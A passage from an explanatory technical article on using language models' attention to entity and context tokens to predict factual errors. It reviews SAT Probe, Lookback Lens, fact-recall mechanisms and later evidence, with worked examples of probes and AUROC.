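# Attention to constraint and context tokens as a predictor of factual errors in language models

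## What attention records, and the two kinds of error it is used to predict

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes many attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each earlier token contributes to that step. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record these weights, and researchers have tried to use them to tell false answers from true ones.

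Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) found in *Attention Satisfies* that Meta's Llama-2 models answer less accurately when their attention to the entity named in a question is weak. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) gave a model a text to work from and identified many of its unsupported statements from how its attention divided between that text and the words it had already written. Both findings are correlations, and how far to trust them depends partly on what an attention weight measures.

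### One question inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. One question Yuksekgonul and colleagues used in their tests was "Tell me the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born in." They followed it with the start of a reply, "The player was born in", so that the model would write the year next.

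The program cuts this text into tokens and looks up a starting vector, a long list of numbers, for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in the smallest Llama-2 model, which has 7 billion parameters). Each layer adds two things to the vector of each token:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $i$ is the token's position and $\ell$ the layer. The vector $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from the layer's attention heads, and $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes one token at a time. Because each layer only adds to what is there, researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Its value at a given layer is called the hidden state. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares the directions in this vector space to sliders that each stand for some property. The heads and MLPs adjust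 the sliders' positions as the token passes through the layers. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token, "in", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

The MLP at "in" has no access to the vector at "Jordan". Only attention moves information between positions, so any information about Jordan that affects the year has to pass through attention heads. This can take more than one step: one head can move the information to a token in between, and a later head can pick it up there.

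A head decides how much to take from each position by scoring every pair of tokens and then turning the scores into shares. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, the score and the attention weight are

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{\left(x_i^{\ell-1} W_Q^{\ell,h}\right)\left(x_j^{\ell-1} W_K^{\ell,h}\right)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad A_{i,j}^{\ell,h} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{i,k}}}$$

The index $i$ marks the token under update ("in") and $j$ the token it draws on ("Jordan"). $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices learned in training. $W_Q$ reduces the hidden state of token $i$ to a vector of $d_h$ numbers called the query, and $W_K$ reduces that of token $j$ to a vector of the same size called the key. The score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ keeps scores from growing with $d_h$, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would hamper training. The right-hand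 formula is the softmax. Its sum runs over token $i$ and all earlier tokens, and dividing by that sum makes the head's weights add up to 1.

Because of that last property, a low weight on "Jordan" can mean either a poor match with "Jordan" or a better match with another token. For example, if a head gives three tokens the scores 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third score rises from 0 to 3 and the others stay the same, the first token's weight falls to 0.24, although its own match with the query has not changed.

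The weight also says nothing about what the head moves. For that there is the attention contribution, the vector that head $h$ actually adds at position $i$ on account of token $j$:

$$a_{i,j}^{\ell,h} = A_{i,j}^{\ell,h}\left(x_j^{\ell-1} W_V^{\ell,h}\right) W_O^{\ell,h}$$

$W_V$ extracts some content from the source token's hidden state, and $W_O$ converts it back to the full width of the residual stream. The sum of these contributions over all heads and source tokens is the $a_i^{\ell}$ of the first formula. Researchers usually reduce a contribution to a single number by taking its norm (its length). A token with a large attention weight adds very little to the residual stream if its transformed content has a small norm, so weight and contribution can rank the same tokens differently.

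Two details of notation in *Attention Satisfies* can confuse a reader working from its formulas. Yuksekgonul and colleagues write the divisor in the attention formula as $\sqrt{d_h/H}$, where $H$ is the number of heads, while the standard form is $\sqrt{d_h}$. They also switch the order of the subscripts. The current token comes first in their general formula, but the source token comes first when they discuss the entity in the question, so their $A_{c,T}$ is the weight that the last token $T$ gives to token $c$.

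### How a fact reaches the last token

Experiments on how models recall facts give a reason to look at attention to "Jordan" in particular. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which cut the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 statements. Finally, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state at a time to its clean value, to see which would bring the answer back.

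Restoring only the state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. The MLPs had a much larger effect than attention at that position (a peak of 6.6 points, against 1.6), whereas attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

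Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested the copying step directly in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. In GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, they blocked the last token from attending to the subject over a window of neighbouring layers by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt, which express what is being asked about the subject, lowered it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers.

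They also looked at the hidden state of the subject's last token just before later attention heads use it. When they converted it into vocabulary tokens, close to half of the top 50 were words that occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off the early MLPs reduced that share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for switching off attention in the same layers. For 68.2% of queries in GPT-2, at least one layer's attention output, when converted into a vocabulary token, matched the model's final answer.

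Under this account, a head in the example copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the early layers load associated facts such as basketball, Chicago and presumably a birth year. The request for a year of birth reaches the final "in". Heads in later layers then use the enriched "Jordan" vector to copy the year to "in". If the account is right, attention from "in" to "Jordan" reflects the step where the year is transferred, so it is a sensible place to look for signs of error.

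Later work complicates the first half of this account more than the second. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that the entity's representation suffices for the answer after layer 4.61 on average in Llama 3.1 8B and after layer 7.97 in Qwen3 8B. Most facts needed several layers, and for about four in five prompts they found a second set of layers that could do the same job. In about half of the Llama cases, some layer before the end of the path also had to pass information to later tokens, which is a reason to record attention at all layers instead of only the upper ones. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that in Qwen-based models the earliest attention layers contribute more to recall at the subject's last token than the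 MLPs do, while GPT and Llama models fit the older account. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the older account as standard, but adds that several mechanisms add up to produce one answer.

A larger gap for this report is that Geva and colleagues kept only queries that the model answered correctly. Their experiments show how delivery works when the model answers correctly, but not whether a wrong answer comes with weak delivery or with successful delivery of a wrong fact.

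### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose the model completes the Jordan prompt with 1965. Jordan was born in 1963, but the prompt doesn't include that fact, so the model had to rely on what it learned in training. This is called a closed-book error. SAT Probe, a detector developed by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, predicts such errors from the model's attention to constraint tokens, which name an entity or condition the answer must satisfy. In this prompt, the constraint tokens are "Michael Jordan".

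Suppose a user pastes in an article that gives the year as 1963 and asks for a summary, and the summary gives 1965. Chuang and colleagues call this a contextual hallucination, meaning that the supplied text contains the correct facts but the output departs from them. Such errors were common in the model they studied, Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4o, a stronger model that they used as a checker, rated only 49.6% of its 1,000 news summaries as correct, and 67.8% of its 2,655 answers to questions about supplied documents. The relevant tokens here are the context tokens, which are all the tokens of the article. The measure is the lookback ratio, which compares attention per context token with attention per token of the model's own output.

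A summary that faithfully repeats a mistake in the article is false, but it is not a contextual hallucination. When a search system retrieves a document that lacks the answer and the model answers incorrectly from memory, the mistake is closer to a closed-book error, even though the model had a document. Someone building a detector has to decide which kind of error the labels mark before choosing which attention to measure.

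### Before the answer or after it

The two signals also become available at different times. Once the model has processed the final "in" of the Jordan prompt, it has computed every attention weight from "in" back to "Michael" and "Jordan" but hasn't generated any digit of the year. A detector can then estimate whether the answer will be wrong, and the operator can decline to answer or pass the question to a larger model.

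The lookback ratio has no value at the last prompt token, because it compares attention to the context with attention to the tokens the model has written, and there are none yet. Chuang and colleagues compute it at each step of a span, which may be an annotated phrase or a fixed window of eight tokens, and average over the span, so the score is available only after the span is written. Software can still use the score to delete or replace the span before a user sees it, but this is detection during writing. In the strict sense, only attention measured at the last prompt token can forecast an error.

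Even the forecast depends partly on how Yuksekgonul and colleagues wrote their prompts. After "The player was born in", the year is the obvious continuation. A chat model given only the question may write a sentence or two before giving the year, so the last token of the prompt may come some way before the point where the model settles on a date.

### Turning weights into a score, and grading the score

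The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so a single pair of tokens yields 1,024 attention weights. Both detectors reduce such a list to one number by logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot v + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $v$ is the list of measurements, $w$ holds a learned coefficient for each one, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training uses many answers labelled right or wrong, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ fits the labels as closely as possible.

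Suppose there are only two heads, and training gives them coefficients of 8 and 4, with a constant of −2. If the heads give "Jordan" weights of 0.30 and 0.10, the total is 2.4 + 0.4 − 2 = 0.8, and $p$ is 0.69. For an obscure player with weights of 0.05 and 0.05, the total is −1.4, and $p$ is 0.20. A small classifier like this, trained on a model's internal quantities, is called a probe. Using a hidden state in the same formula instead of the attention weights gives a residual-stream probe, the main alternative to attention-based methods.

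Researchers mostly grade such detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six correct-wrong pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector no better than chance gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

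AUROC is a better measure than plain accuracy when the numbers of right and wrong answers are very different. For example, the smallest Llama-2 model got 18% of the basketball birth years right. A detector that labels every answer as wrong would be correct 82% of the time on those questions, but its AUROC would be 0.5.

However, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the five-answer example would leave it at 0.83, so it cannot show whether answers with $p$ = 0.69 are right 69% of the time. It also doesn't measure how a detector performs at a given cut-off. If the detector flags every answer scoring below 0.5 in the same example, it raises two alarms, one of them false, and misses one of the two errors.

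## Predicting a wrong answer from attention to the entities in the question

SAT Probe uses the attention weights from the last token of a prompt to the entity in the question to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2024, with tests on Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Stronger models have long since replaced those 2023 models, so the scores are now only of historical interest, but developers can repeat the procedure on any model whose attention weights they can access.

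### A question as a set of constraints

The method starts from a definition. A factual question is a set of pairs, one for each condition that the answer has to meet:

$$\mathcal{C} = \{(C_1, V_1), \dots, (C_K, V_K)\}$$

$C_k$ is the run of tokens that names the condition. The verifier $V_k$ is a function that returns 1 if the answer meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. An answer $Y$ is a factual error if $V_k(Y) = 0$ for at least one $k$.

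The Jordan question has one pair, in which $C_1$ is "Michael Jordan" and $V_1$ returns 1 for 1963 and 0 for any other year. Another test question asks for a book "written by Ernest Hemingway" and "published during 1923-1939", so it has two pairs. Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* fails the date constraint because it came out in 1952. *The Great Gatsby* came out in 1925 but fails the author constraint because Fitzgerald wrote it. A single right-or-wrong label would not distinguish these two errors.

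Under this definition, SAT Probe doesn't measure attention to "year" or "born" in the Jordan question, even though Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention to such words also makes the right answer less likely. If the model identifies the right player but gives the year he turned professional, its attention to his name may still look normal.

### From attention weights to a probability

For a question with one constraint, the procedure of Yuksekgonul and colleagues comes down to five steps.

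1. Mark the constraint tokens in each question.
2. Run the model on the prompt, and record the weight that every head in every layer gives from the last prompt token to each constraint token. (Fast attention code often discards these weights, so this may need a slower setting.)
3. For each head, keep only the largest of those weights. This leaves 1,024 numbers per question for the 7B model, 1,600 for the 13B model and 5,120 for the 70B model, however long the name is.
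4. Let the model answer, label each answer with the verifier, and split the questions into a training set and a test set. Rescale each head's number so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the training set.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the training labels, with an L1 penalty on its coefficients.

Making a prediction for a new question then requires only the first three steps, the same rescaling and the fitted formula. The verifier is used only during training.

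The method takes the maximum attention over a name's tokens because the most informative token isn't always in the same place. Meng and colleagues found that the last token of the subject matters most for recall, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues generally saw the same pattern. For the player Kelly Oubre Jr., however, the model attended very little to "Jr." and most to "Oubre", so using only the last token would understate its attention to the name. Averaging over all the tokens would give a long name with one informative token a lower score than a short one.

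Rescaling matters because of the penalty. Some heads may give the name a typical weight of 0.3 and others 0.002, and a head of the latter kind would need an enormous coefficient to have any effect. In the notation of scikit-learn, a common software library, the regression minimises

$$\sum_j |w_j| + C \sum_n \log\left(1 + e^{-y_n (w \cdot v_n + b)}\right)$$

where $v_n$ holds the rescaled numbers for question $n$, and $y_n$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The sum over questions shrinks as the predictions fit the labels, and the sum of absolute coefficients grows with every head the formula relies on. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set $C$ to 0.05, a low value that makes the penalty strong and pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. Some restraint of this kind is necessary. Their smallest dataset has 756 questions, far fewer than the 5,120 heads of the 70B model, and without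 a penalty the regression could fit the training labels perfectly by chance.

The surviving heads are not necessarily the ones that deliver facts, because an L1 penalty tends to keep one of several similar features and drop the rest more or less arbitrarily. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. It used a different attention measure on newer models and found that the signal was spread over many heads and that removing individual heads had little effect.

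### Two constraints, and the assumption in the product

When a question has several constraints, SAT Probe computes a probability for each and multiplies the results. The invented example below uses the Hemingway question and a model with two heads. It counts each date as one token to keep the arithmetic short.

| Constraint | Head | Weights on its tokens | Maximum | Training mean (standard deviation) | Rescaled |
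|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 1 | Ernest 0.05, Hemingway 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.20 (0.08) | 1.5 |
| Author | 2 | Ernest 0.12, Hemingway 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 (0.04) | 0.5 |
| Dates | 1 | 1923 0.04, 1939 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 (0.04) | −1.0 |
| Dates | 2 | 1923 0.20, 1939 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.15 (0.05) | 1.0 |

Suppose the classifier for authors has coefficients of 1.0 and 0.4 and a constant of −0.2. Its total is 1.5 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82 that the book is by Hemingway. The classifier for dates has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.9 and a constant of −1.2. Its total is −0.5 + 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.8, which gives a probability of 0.31 that the book meets the date constraint. The estimated probability that the whole answer is correct is 0.82 × 0.31, or 0.25, and the answer is more likely to be wrong about the date than about the author.

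Multiplying the probabilities of meeting each condition is correct only if the two outcomes are independent given the attention weights. This is doubtful for the book questions, because the labelling program of Yuksekgonul and colleagues marked both conditions as failed when it could not find the model's title in Wikidata, a public database of facts. An invented title therefore always fails on both author and date.

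The published error rates suggest how strongly the two constraints are linked. On the test questions for the 7B model, about 39% of answers had the right author, 10% had the right date and 9% had both. If the constraints were unrelated, only about 4% would have both. (These percentages follow from the error rates of a baseline that gives every answer the same score. A separate list of success rates is inconsistent, since it has 13% for both constraints but only 11% for the date alone.) Some of the excess may be harmless, because questions about well-known books could produce strong attention to both constraints, which would raise the two probabilities together.

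In the example, the two probabilities alone only narrow the chance of a fully correct answer to between 0.13 and 0.31. Their product is too low whenever the conditions tend to be met or missed together. This has little effect on AUROC as long as the answers keep the same ranking, but a rule such as "answer only above 0.5" would reject too many good answers. A developer who has labels for whole answers can avoid assuming independence by training a small final regression on the two probabilities.

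### Attention, accuracy and popularity

Before training any detector, Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked at what makes a question hard. Accuracy was lower for obscure entities and for questions that few answers could satisfy, such as those asking for a word that starts and ends with particular letters. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of site links on its Wikidata page, which is over 90 for Michael Jordan and under 10 for the Israeli player Gur Shelef. Larger models did better at every level of popularity, and their advantage was clearest for less popular players.

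They then sorted the birth-year questions into groups by the attention contribution from the player's name, summed over layers, and found that accuracy rose with the contribution. They also compared the model's 25 most confident answers with its 25 least confident, and found that contributions were strong for accurate answers and weak for wrong ones. The grouped result is better evidence, because a comparison of extremes would look striking even if the relationship in between were loose. They pointed out that the direction of the relationship was not certain beforehand, since more attention could just as well have gone with more errors.

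They also concluded that larger models attend more to constraints and succeed more. To compare models, they divided each model's attention by the largest total it reached in the dataset. When a player's name received relatively high attention in the larger model and relatively low attention in the smaller one, often only the larger model was right. Because the comparison is relative, it doesn't show that the larger model gave names a bigger share of its attention in absolute terms.

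Attention to a person's name is a good predictor of how popular the person is. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted a player's number of site links, a measure of popularity, from the attention weights alone, using half of the 4,022 players with at least 15 links. On the other half, predicted and actual popularity had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models. (Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.) A probe trained to predict correctness from attention could therefore be doing little more than distinguishing famous players from obscure ones, which is easier to do with a page-view count.

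Popularity remains a relevant baseline for newer models, but it now reflects whether they can recall a fact more than whether they have encoded it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. The two groups differed little in how often models had encoded the fact, and much more in how often models could recall an encoded fact directly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that correct recall made up 5% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers about the least-viewed subjects and 52% of its answers about the most-viewed. But another 14% of the answers about the most-viewed subjects were errors of a kind that hardly occurs with obscure subjects. Popularity often can't separate these errors from correct answers, so a useful detector has to do better than popularity on such cases.

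### How well SAT Probe ranked the answers

The test covered ten datasets totaling about 44,000 questions. Four single-constraint sets came from Wikidata: birth years of basketball players, founding years of football clubs, film directors and song performers. Three smaller ones, on mother tongue, citizenship and headquarters location, came from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of facts. The remaining three had two constraints each: books by author and date, Nobel laureates by place of birth, and words by first and last letter. Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten random splits into training and test questions. For the two-constraint sets, they put both orderings of each constraint pair on the same side of the split, so that the probe wasn't trained on "starts with e and ends with r" and then tested on the reversed wording.

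They compared the probe with two simple alternatives that need no training. Confidence is the probability the model assigned to its own answer. Popularity is the number of site links, which they had only for the four Wikidata sets. These are the AUROCs for the smallest and largest models, where "combined" is a probe that takes confidence as an input along with the attention weights.

| Question asks for | 7B: SAT Probe | 7B: confidence | 7B: combined | 70B: SAT Probe | 70B: confidence | 70B: combined |
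|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's birth year | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Club's founding year | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Film's director | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Song's performer | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Headquarters | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Citizenship | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
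| Mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues concluded that SAT Probe performs comparably to confidence, which is fair on average, but the results vary widely. Across the seven question types and three model sizes, SAT Probe scored higher than confidence in 6 of 21 comparisons, all on citizenship and mother tongue. It tied in one and scored lower in 14. On birth years, confidence improved with model size, from 0.82 to 0.86 to 0.91, while the 70B model's attention was no more informative than the 7B model's.

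Citizenship questions give the strongest evidence for using attention to predict errors. Confidence barely predicted errors on these questions (0.51 for the 7B model), but attention to the person's name still separated right answers from wrong ones to some degree. The 0.98 for mother tongue is harder to interpret. If a model got nearly all the French speakers right and nearly everyone else wrong, a probe could score well just by recognising French names. Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't test for this kind of shortcut.

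The benefit to an operator is easier to see from error rates at the two ends of the ranking. The 7B model got 82% of the birth years wrong. Its error rate was 95% in the fifth of answers that SAT Probe ranked lowest and still 47% in the fifth it ranked highest. No cut-off makes a model that weak trustworthy. The 70B model got 34% wrong, with error rates of 73% in the lowest fifth and 6% in the highest. Confidence did clearly better on the same questions, with error rates of 88% and 1%.

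On the two-constraint questions, SAT Probe beat confidence in 6 of 9 comparisons, though its AUROC was often low. On the word questions, its AUROC was 0.63 with the 7B model and 0.77 with the 70B model, compared with 0.59 and 0.66 for confidence.

Adding confidence to the attention weights usually helped. Among the 21 single-constraint comparisons, the combined probe scored higher than confidence alone in 13, the same in 7 and lower in one. This is probably the most useful result for someone who already logs confidence, because it means attention contains some information that confidence lacks. But on citizenship with the 70B model, adding confidence lowered the attention probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.70. An unstable fit is a plausible reason, since the probe had more than 5,000 inputs and there were only 958 questions.

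SAT Probe also scored higher than popularity in all 12 comparisons where both were available. The margin ranged from 0.01 for football clubs with the 70B model (0.77 against 0.76) to 0.18 for film directors with the same model (0.73 against 0.55). So the probe picks up something besides fame, or at least measures fame better than site links do. Training a probe on popularity and attention together would help distinguish these explanations by showing how much the attention weights add. Yuksekgonul and colleagues combined attention with confidence in this way, but not with popularity.

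They also tried a version of the probe that uses the norms of the attention contributions instead of the attention weights. They judged the weights better, but that holds mainly for questions with two constraints (for books with the 13B model, weights scored 0.82 and contributions 0.76). With one constraint, the two versions performed almost equally, and contributions did better on citizenship with the 7B model (0.76 against 0.71). Weights are simpler to record, which is reason enough to start with them.

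### Finding the condition that failed, and stopping early

SAT Probe gives a separate probability for each condition, so it can show which one an answer violates, whereas confidence is a single number for the whole answer. How well this works varies a lot by condition. For the 7B model, AUROC was 0.84 for a book's author and 0.71 for its date, and 0.85 for a word's first letter but only 0.62 for its last. The weak result for last letters matters because the model got them right less than one time in four, compared with about nine times in ten for first letters.

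Attention's other advantage over confidence is that a detector can use it earlier, because the lower layers compute their attention weights before the upper layers run. With the 7B and 13B models, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that weights from the first half of the layers predicted failure about as well as weights from all of them on most datasets. Stopping there saved about 50% of the running time on failures. The saving applies only to questions that the operator then abandons or sends to a larger model. A question that passes the check takes the full running time, and a false alarm loses an answer that would have been correct.

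With the 70B model, the upper layers added more, and stopping halfway reduced accuracy somewhat. A later measurement also suggests that halfway isn't a safe default. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) measures attention to people's names in a fine-tuned model with 28 layers, at the point where the model starts to state a fact about the person. Attention peaked in layers 12 to 24, so a detector that stopped at layer 14 would miss most of the peak. A developer has to find the stopping layer separately for each model, by training the probe on successively more layers and seeing where the AUROC levels off.

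### One probe for every type of question

Using a separate probe for each kind of fact, such as birth years or directors, would be impractical for a general assistant. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore combined half of each of the seven single-constraint datasets to train a single probe, and tested it on the other halves. They concluded that it still predicted errors better than popularity did and was competitive with the individual probes, with only minor fluctuations.

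The paper's figures support this for the 7B model. The average AUROC over the seven datasets fell only from 0.82 to 0.80, and the pooled probe beat popularity on all four datasets that allowed a comparison. For the 70B model, the average fell from 0.80 to 0.74, with a drop of 0.10 on song performers. On football clubs, the pooled probe scored 0.71 and popularity 0.76, so the claim that the probe remains better than popularity fails in that case. The claim holds in the other 11 comparisons, though the probe's lead shrank to 0.02 on birth years with the 70B model.

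Different heads probably matter for different kinds of fact, so a single set of coefficients has to compromise between them. The larger model has five times as many heads, which could allow more specialisation, though nobody has shown that this caused the drop. The pooled probe was trained on every type of question in the test, so the result doesn't show how well it would do on a new type.

### What the tests leave out

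Every experiment gave SAT Probe the constraint tokens in advance. This is easy when a program writes the questions from a template, but a real user might ask "when was that guy from the Bulls who tried baseball born?", which doesn't name the player. Someone has to decide which words to treat as the constraint, and that choice affects what the measurement means. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) found that blocking attention to a question's key words changed the model's output much more than blocking attention to randomly chosen words, so a detector that marks the wrong tokens would presumably lose much of its signal. A second language model can mark the tokens, but this requires another model call and can introduce more mistakes.

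The labels are also rough. For single-constraint questions, an answer counted as correct only if it began with exactly the expected tokens. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledged that this adds noise, and they worded the prompts to make the expected format likely. Exact matching suits birth years well, but for a prompt such as "Mahmoud Fawzi has a citizenship from", it would mark "the Arab Republic of Egypt" as an error if the expected answer was "Egypt". A probe trained on such labels learns partly to predict phrasing. For books and Nobel laureates, GPT-3.5 compared the model's answer with Wikidata entries, so GPT-3.5's mistakes entered the labels.

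The choice of questions also limits the results. The basketball set includes only players with at least five site links, which leaves out the most obscure players, even though real users might ask about them. The word questions use all 676 pairs of first and last letters. It is hard to think of any English word for some pairs, such as j and q, although the paper describes every question as having at least one answer.

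Finally, Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not compare SAT Probe with a probe on hidden states, which would not require identifying the constraint tokens. SAT Probe predicts errors better than the model's confidence does on some datasets, but this doesn't show that attention is the best internal signal for predicting them.

### Evidence from newer models

Several works from 2025 and 2026 measure attention to constraint tokens in other models, but none reruns SAT Probe. The closest, *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026), uses 300 hand-written questions about financial, medical and transport rules, each with one correct and one incorrect single-token answer. Marín fed the model each question with both answers in turn and measured the share of the answer token's attention that went to the constraint tokens. In six Llama, Mistral, Gemma and StableLM models with 1 to 13 billion parameters,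 the average share was 0.60 to 0.65 with the correct answer and 0.42 to 0.46 with the incorrect one.

The gap is large and in the same direction as in the Llama-2 results. But Marín chose the answers and measured attention from the answer token itself, so the measurement can't predict what a model will generate. The gap may also arise simply because a correct answer is closer in meaning to the constraint words, since attention between related words tends to be stronger. Marín proposes a control that replaces the wrong answer with random tokens, to test whether the model is responding to falsehood or merely adjusting to whatever token comes next.

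Other researchers have extended the idea from facts to instructions, such as a required format. Their results conflict, though they concern different kinds of failure. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tracks average attention to the instruction's tokens while a model writes. Where step-by-step reasoning made a model worse at following instructions, attention to them was generally lower during the final answer. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) links failure to more attention on the constraint tokens. In that paper, the model fails at the underlying task, such as a maths problem, after someone has added a constraint to it. Strong attention to an instruction can therefore accompany both following the instruction and getting the problem wrong.

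The clearest reversal is in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026). The study gave ten Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even if X is false, but the models often checked whether X was true instead and answered no. For false claims, a larger share of the last prompt token's attention went to X when the model answered wrongly. The average difference was in this direction in all ten models and was statistically significant in nine, also after correcting for the length of X.

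This doesn't contradict the findings on birth years, because the task here is to confirm a belief, not recall a fact. The right answer doesn't depend on whether X is true, even though X looks like the obvious constraint to mark. When Nguyen and Salim reduced attention to X while the model answered, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false claims rose from 59% to 71%, but the other nine models showed little or no clear benefit. A developer who generalized from the Llama-2 results and flagged weak attention as a sign of error would be wrong on this task, where errors go with stronger attention. A trained probe can learn a negative coefficient if its training questions include the task.

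*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) compares Llama-3.1 8B's attention to preceding tokens, grouped by distance, in correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Attention differed substantially only for the two tokens just before the current one, and hardly at all for earlier tokens. The name in a question usually lies further back, which is a reason for caution about using attention to names to predict errors. However, grouping tokens by distance mixes names with every other kind of word, so averaging could hide a difference specific to names.

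*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) measures how widely each head spreads its attention over all tokens, without singling out the constraint tokens. One version of its detector feeds these values into a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, as SAT Probe does with its maximum weights. The paper compares the detector with nine other methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 families, but not with SAT Probe. It is therefore an open question whether marking the entity is still worth the effort on those models. A developer could test this on a particular model with little extra work, because both detectors can use the same recorded attention weights and labelled answers.

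## Why attention to an entity weakens, and when a wrong answer shows strong attention

Weak attention to a name often accompanies a wrong answer, but that correlation doesn't show which causes which, or whether something else causes both. A developer could correct errors by raising attention if weak attention causes them, but this would achieve little if missing knowledge causes both the weak attention and the errors. In that case, a detector that looks for weak attention would also miss any error that has another cause.

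### Three readings of one correlation

Suppose a model gives the wrong birth year for an obscure basketball player, and its attention to his name is weak. One possible cause is that the early layers write the right year into the vector at his name, but later attention heads copy too little information from that position.

Attention to an entity can also weaken because the model lacks the relevant fact. If the model did not learn a person's birth year in training, the vector at that person's name contains nothing that matches the queries of the attention heads that collect facts. The softmax then gives most of these heads' attention to other tokens, and the model writes a plausible year.

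The popularity of a name may also explain why weak attention predicts errors. Rare names might receive less attention regardless of what the model has stored about them, and models also make more errors about rare names. Attention would then measure how familiar a name is and contain no information about the particular fact in the question.

These explanations can all be partly true, since popularity probably affects accuracy mainly by determining which facts the model learns. But they lead to different predictions. Raising attention to the name should correct answers only if delivery is the problem. If popularity fully explains the link between attention and errors, attention should not predict errors among equally popular players.

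### Known and unknown names

The clearest evidence on what changes attention to a name comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models about nearly 35,000 players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

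Ferrando and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to look for directions in the residual stream that separate the two groups. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, is active when its direction appears in the sum. They scored each latent by how much more often it was active at the last token of known names than of unknown names, or the reverse. They then ranked latents from all layers by their lowest score across the four entity types and chose the highest, so that one latent would work for players and songs alike.

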